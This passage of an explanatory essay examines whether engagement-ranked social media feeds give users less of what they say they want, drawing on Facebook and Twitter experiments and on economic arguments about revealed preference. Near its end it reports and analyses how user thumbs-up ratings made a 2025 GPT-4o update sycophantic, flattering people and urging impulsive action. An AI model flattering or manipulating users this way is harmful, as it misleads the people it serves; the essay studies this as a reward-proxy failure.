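Four weeks later, participants had unfollowed only 5% of the pages they had added. Among those who let the researchers track their browsing, following a page more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet's website over the next month. Satisfaction with the news on Facebook rose significantly among participants who had received both the list and the reliability ratings.

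Participants might have chosen respectable outlets to please the researchers. To check this, Braghieri and colleagues gave up their access to another group's Facebook data before giving that group the list and reliability ratings. Nearly all of those who completed the final survey agreed to restore access. This group's pages had also become more reliable, and the improvement didn't differ significantly from that of the group the researchers could observe throughout.

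Still, the list influenced what people chose. It included outlets from across the political spectrum but none with low reliability ratings, and few people added pages that weren't on it. The researchers simulated random choices from the same list, and these didn't reproduce the results, so participants were exercising some judgement. But a different list could have led them to different pages that they also considered an improvement.

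It is also unclear whether participants got the kind of balance they wanted. Their average slant became more moderate mainly because they added outlets from the other side rather than switching to centrist ones. For example, someone who follows two pages with a slant of −0.6 and adds one at +0.6 moves their average from −0.6 to −0.2, but still follows no moderate pages. That may suit a person who wants to hear both sides, but not one who wants less partisan reporting.

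Ranking by users' answers reduced the number of posts from the other political side in the Twitter audit, whereas deliberate choice increased the number of opposing outlets in the Facebook experiment. Choosing a news outlet is different from rating a stranger's political post, and the list in the Facebook experiment made opposing outlets easy to find. People may want the other side's news but not posts from its angriest supporters in their feed.

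The Facebook experiment changed which pages people followed, not how Facebook ranked their posts, so it doesn't directly test engagement as a proxy. It does show that the reverse-chronological baseline can partly reflect decisions about whom to follow that people hardly thought about. If people revised their follow lists before a comparison like the Twitter audit, the chronological feed would probably contain more posts they wanted. The engagement feed's small overall advantage in that audit could then shrink or disappear, even if the ranking formula stayed the same.

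## Whether the gap shows a failing proxy or two imperfect measures

People engage with some posts that they say they don't want to see. Engagement ranking may be failing them, or clicks and survey answers may simply be two rough measures that disagree. The argument that the proxy is failing has four steps:

1. Platforms use engagement as a sign of what users want to see.
2. Users' ratings of individual posts measure the same thing independently.
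3. Selecting posts by predicted engagement lowers those ratings compared with a stated baseline.
4. Engagement ranking therefore gives users less of what they want than the baseline would, which is proxy divergence.

The conclusion can't be broader than the evidence for step 3. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking lowered ratings for political posts (−0.18 SD) but slightly raised them for the feed as a whole (+0.06 SD). These ratings can establish, at most, that the proxy diverged for political posts on Twitter in February 2023.

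None of the steps is about polarization. Milli and colleagues found that political posts in the engagement feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed (+0.75 SD) and left readers angrier (+0.37 SD). These findings concern content and momentary reactions, and the researchers leave open whether months of such posts make people dislike the other side more.

The argument doesn't depend on hostile posts. If a feed filled up with dull quizzes that people tapped through out of habit but said they would rather not see, all four steps could hold without any change in anyone's politics. Hostility matters here only as one possible reason why users rated the political posts lower.

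### What the platform is aiming at

A company may care about what users want only to the extent that providing it brings them back or sells advertisements. Kleinberg et al. concede that there is no problem if the goal is only to maximize engagement. According to Cunningham, platforms' leaders treat long-run retention as the most important measure and would generally sacrifice a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention. Engagement ranking does raise retention, so for such a company the proxy has not failed.

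Companies describe their target differently. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram ranks posts to create value for users, not to keep them on the platform as long as possible.

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point when he testified in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube addict children. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). The opposing lawyer showed jurors internal milestones that projected daily use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that the milestones reflected an effort to maximize scrolling.

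Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more." Even if that is true, a ranking system depends on the converse, that if people use something more, it is valuable. When a lawyer asked whether people might also do something more because of addiction, Zuckerberg said this could be true but he didn't think it applied here.

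Zuckerberg was defending his company in a lawsuit, and Arcamona and colleagues were defending their employer's product. If their statements are insincere, step 1 is wrong about the company's motives. But users and regulators could still judge the feed by whether it shows people what they want, and the ratings would be just as relevant to that judgment.

The company's motive matters more for the remedy. A company that wants to please its users but misreads them should welcome better surveys, while one that wants revenue will use surveys only where pleasing users increases it. Pleasing users may sometimes do so. Multiple platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link, and the researchers know of no clear public evidence either way.

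### How far to trust the ratings

Small changes in a question can change the answers. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that asking users whether a post makes them angry often gets noticeably different answers from asking whether it would anger people in general. Several participants also said that when users rated whether something was worth their time on a five-point scale, it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5, because that is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding," with three grades of good in between.

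Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could also try different wordings of a survey question until it finds an innocuous one that justifies demoting posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

Much of this matters less when the same person answers the same question about two feeds. If the wording inflates ratings by half a point, both feeds gain half a point and the difference between them stays the same. A scale on which nearly everything gets a 4 or 5 would tend to hide a difference. Milli and colleagues also preregistered their analysis, so they couldn't search for a question that gave the result they expected.

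A bias that affects one feed more than the other is harder to deal with. People may deny wanting the quarrels they enjoy because they answer as the readers they would like to be. The engagement feed contained more quarrels, so these denials would count against it more.

Hostile posts made up 37% of the political posts in the audit's chronological feed and 44% in its engagement feed. Users said they wanted 59.8% of the political posts in the first and 55.7% in the second. By a rough calculation, users' false denials that they wanted hostile posts would have to lower the "yes" rate for those posts by about 59 points (4.1 / 0.07) to explain the whole 4.1-point drop.

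Users would then have said yes to about 82% of the other political posts and only 23% of the hostile ones, so hostile posts would make up about 16% of the political posts they said they wanted. But in the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers, posts attacking the other side alone made up 33% of political posts. People admitted to wanting hostile posts far more often than this explanation allows. A general reluctance to admit enjoying politics wouldn't explain the drop either, because it would lower the ratings of both feeds.

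Platforms have also found that users don't always give the respectable answer in surveys. Cunningham writes that companies have often been disappointed to learn how positively users regard "sensitive" content, which he says includes nudity, bad language and partisan speech. This makes survey answers more believable, but it also means that engagement and what users say they want may not diverge for some of this content.

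In other comparisons, both measures seem imperfect. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, compared the interests listed in 698 users' profiles with the stories they clicked on. The category a user clicked most was among the listed interests 77% of the time. But on average, the three categories a user clicked most made up only 26% of the weight in that user's profile. The audit concludes that profiles capture people's main interests better than they capture the full range of what people read. Someone who lists science as an interest can spend election week reading about politics without contradicting themselves, and neither measure is obviously wrong.

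A study's method can also affect which mismatches count as a gap. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* gave young adults a fixed budget of coins to divide among posts according to how much they wanted to see similar ones. This forces a trade-off that a yes-or-no question doesn't. The participants also had one minute to browse a mock feed of eight posts. The researchers counted a gap only when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none, so their measure would miss someone who spent most of the coins on serious reporting and then scrolled past it.

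Choices with consequences also help test whether people mean what they say they want. People who set limits on their own apps, or change which news pages they follow when given a list, are doing more than telling a researcher what sounds good. These choices are about time spent and accounts followed, so they can't confirm the −0.18 SD result for political posts. They mainly make it more believable that people sincerely want something different from what they do.

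### The case for trusting what people do

Sincere answers aren't automatically better evidence than behaviour. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim defends judging people's welfare by their choices. He starts from the premise that people are the best judges of their own well-being. Their lives are their own, and others have no direct access to their experiences and can only make educated guesses about how they feel.

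Bernheim accepts that people often choose badly, as behavioural economists have shown, but he distinguishes judgements about what people care about for its own sake from judgements about how to get it. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears. Her belief about the box was mistaken, but her taste in fruit was not. Bernheim argues that economic research has exposed mistakes about how to get things, but none about what to care about.

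By this standard, a person who taps a misleading headline in a feed would be making a mistake, like Norma with the yellow box. But many people who read political quarrels every night know what they are getting. A researcher who calls their habit a failure of self-control may only be expressing a different opinion about how to spend an evening.

Bernheim also doubts that people have a complete set of "true preferences" in their heads. He thinks it more likely that they weigh up their feelings only when they need to choose or answer a question, and that the weights depend on the situation. A survey answer would then be another judgement shaped by its situation, rather than evidence of what the person wanted all along.

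Behavioural economists who correct people's choices for psychological errors often assume that a rational agent with consistent preferences lies beneath those errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see little reason to believe in such an agent. Their objection also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

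People who have worked on platforms make more practical arguments. Arcamona and colleagues say that choosing to engage strongly indicates that people are getting genuine value, and that users know best what they want to see. They note that news organizations also judge their success by views and clicks. They also say that without ranking, people on Instagram were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from their close connections.

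SiliconANGLE (2020) reports a blunter argument by the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth. He compared the platform to sugar, which people should take in moderation, and said that someone who wants to eat sugar and die early holds "a valid position."

Quick choices can also be good ones. Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that automatic responses sometimes beat deliberate ones when the environment is fairly predictable and people have had a lot of practice. A regular user has scrolled past thousands of posts and learned which accounts are worth stopping for. A researcher's question about a post is less familiar, and the user loses nothing by answering carelessly.

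This is a strong defence of respecting people's choices, but a weaker one of engagement ranking. A choice in Bernheim's sense means taking one option when another is available. Someone who replies to an infuriating post is choosing between replying and staying silent, not between that post and another, because the platform has already shown it to them. They can prefer to reply and still prefer that the post had never appeared.

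Bernheim also thinks self-reports, such as survey answers, can help economists predict what people would choose when nobody has observed them making a well-informed choice. Asking users whether they want to see posts like a particular one serves that purpose, since feeds rarely let them make that choice directly.

Bernheim's approach doesn't always give a single answer, however. If someone would accept anywhere from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked, and both answers are valid, Bernheim concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. Similarly, there may be no single answer to what a user wants if they deliberately search for political arguments at night and block them in the morning. Engagement would then have no fixed target to diverge from.

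### What it means that users return

Defenders of revealed preference can also point to retention. People can stop using a platform at any time, and most don't.

People can keep returning to a platform while getting little from it, or even while wishing it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the experiment with college students, found that TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the standard economic measure, which takes everyone else's use as given. When the researchers also counted the loss from being left out while others use the platforms, the value became negative.

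In platforms' long-running tests, users with chronological feeds return less than users with engagement feeds. The fear of being left out should affect both groups about equally, because their friends are on the same platform, so something about the feeds must cause the difference. Stronger temptation or better spam filters may explain part of it, but the simplest explanation for much of it is that people found more to like in engagement feeds, which fits the audit's slightly higher overall ratings for them.

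A higher return rate is also compatible with lower ratings for political posts. If a feed's sport posts and jokes improve while its political posts get worse, many people will come back more often. A company that tracks only retention will count this as a success and have no reason to look at the political posts.

### One comparison between two different systems

Step 3 also has a weakness, because the chronological feed differs from the engagement feed in more than its level of optimization. It leaves out strangers' posts and favours accounts that post all day. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center describes chronological feeds as simple recommendation systems that rank by recency. It adds that messaging services such as WhatsApp, which show messages in order, seem to share many of the problems of engagement-based social media.

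This doesn't matter much for the narrow claim. Proxy divergence has to be measured against a stated baseline, and the baseline here is a feed that Twitter users could switch to. If they would have rated the political posts in that feed more highly, the engagement feed served them worse in that respect, whatever the reason.

The difference between the systems matters more for claims that optimizing for engagement caused the lower ratings, or that more optimization would lower them further. Let z be how strongly a feed selects for engagement, and suppose the live feed was at z = 3. The table shows three invented relationships between z and users' ratings of political posts, all consistent with the one measured result.

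| Strength of selection, z | Steady decline | Rise, then fall | Constant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 SD | +0.14 SD | −0.18 SD |
| 2 | −0.12 SD | +0.08 SD | −0.18 SD |
| 3 (live feed) | −0.18 SD | −0.18 SD | −0.18 SD |
| 4 | −0.24 SD | −0.64 SD | −0.18 SD |

In the first case, the feed improves gradually as the ranking relies less on engagement. In the second, a moderate reliance on engagement produces a better feed than chronological order, but too much produces a very bad one. In the third, relying less on engagement changes nothing because the gap has another cause, perhaps the mix of accounts.

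A platform could tell these cases apart by ranking the same candidate posts several times, giving engagement more weight each time, and asking users about the results. Researchers who build their own feeds, as Brady's team did on Bluesky, could run a smaller version of this test.

The existing evidence is tentative and mixed. Facebook users were more likely to rate the most widely seen posts as bad for the world. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. Both findings suggest a decline at the top, but neither measures whether people wanted the posts in their own feeds. The Twitter audit did measure this, and ratings didn't clearly fall towards the top of the feed. However, that comparison covered only ten posts, all of which had already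 ranked above well over a thousand others.

### When a company optimizes what people say

If engagement is an unreliable proxy, a system could rank by users' own ratings instead, but ratings are also a proxy and can fail in the same way once the system optimizes them. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how this might happen.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, much as a social media platform weights likes and replies. For this update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

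The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's explanation is that the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this:

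| | Primary signal | Thumbs-up signal | Score if thumbs-up counts half | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

The people rating the answers judge them the same way in the last two columns. The only change is that the company gives their ratings more weight, and training now favours flattery.

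A thumbs-up resembles a survey answer more than a click, since its purpose is to rate one response. But only people who choose to press the button give a rating, whereas a platform can survey a random sample. People also rate a response straight away, before they know how the advice turned out. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

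Before the release, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it largely because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. None of the release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

The case is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI said only that the ratings had "likely" amplified the problem, and it published no figures on how much each change contributed. A defender of stated preference could also argue that test users got what they liked and that OpenAI overruled them. The company said it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

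*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. His worry is a reason to keep ratings out of training. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its account suggests keeping ratings but checking them against other signals.

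A feed that ranks by ratings is at first less prone to this problem than a language model, because it can only choose among posts that people have already written, while the model can produce whatever wording earns approval. But if a platform gave a large weight to "worth your time" ratings, some writers would learn to write uplifting stories that people feel they ought to approve of. Ranking by ratings could also favour posts from the reader's own political side, as it did in the Twitter audit.

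Buttons are also easier to manipulate than random surveys. Cunningham and colleagues describe how people strategically report or block posts to change what others see, and how platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count.

### What AI safety arguments can take from this

The Twitter audit adds a measurement to the recommender example that writers on AI safety often use. Users gave lower ratings to the political posts that the deployed system selected than to those a very simple rule would have shown them.

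The overall average concealed this, because users' ratings of the feed as a whole improved slightly. Similarly, OpenAI's tests could show that users liked the new model but not that it had become more sycophantic. Both cases are reasons to check a proxy separately for different kinds of content or behaviour, especially those where people might react strongly to something they don't value.

The evidence doesn't support Stuart Russell's version of the example, in which the algorithm changes people's preferences so that they become easier to predict. To do that deliberately, a system would have to choose posts for their effect on what the user will like later. X's published formula instead predicts reactions to each post and adds them up. People's tastes may well shift as a result, but none of the studies shows a system selecting posts in order to shift them, hiding what it was doing, or resisting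 correction. X was able to make replies count for less by changing a number in its formula.

Arguments about more capable AI often also need the premise that stronger optimization makes the mismatch worse. The feed evidence can't show this, because a single comparison is consistent with a widening divergence, a constant one, and many other patterns. The effects measured so far are also small, and are little help in predicting what a much more powerful system would do.

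A mismatch can arise without anyone acting strategically. Kleinberg et al. give the example of software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, but the researchers know of no such software that accounts for fatigue. It learns to predict what a radiologist would say, even a tired one, while hospitals want to know what is wrong with the patient. A more accurate model alone wouldn't fix this, because it would also reproduce the tired diagnoses more accurately.
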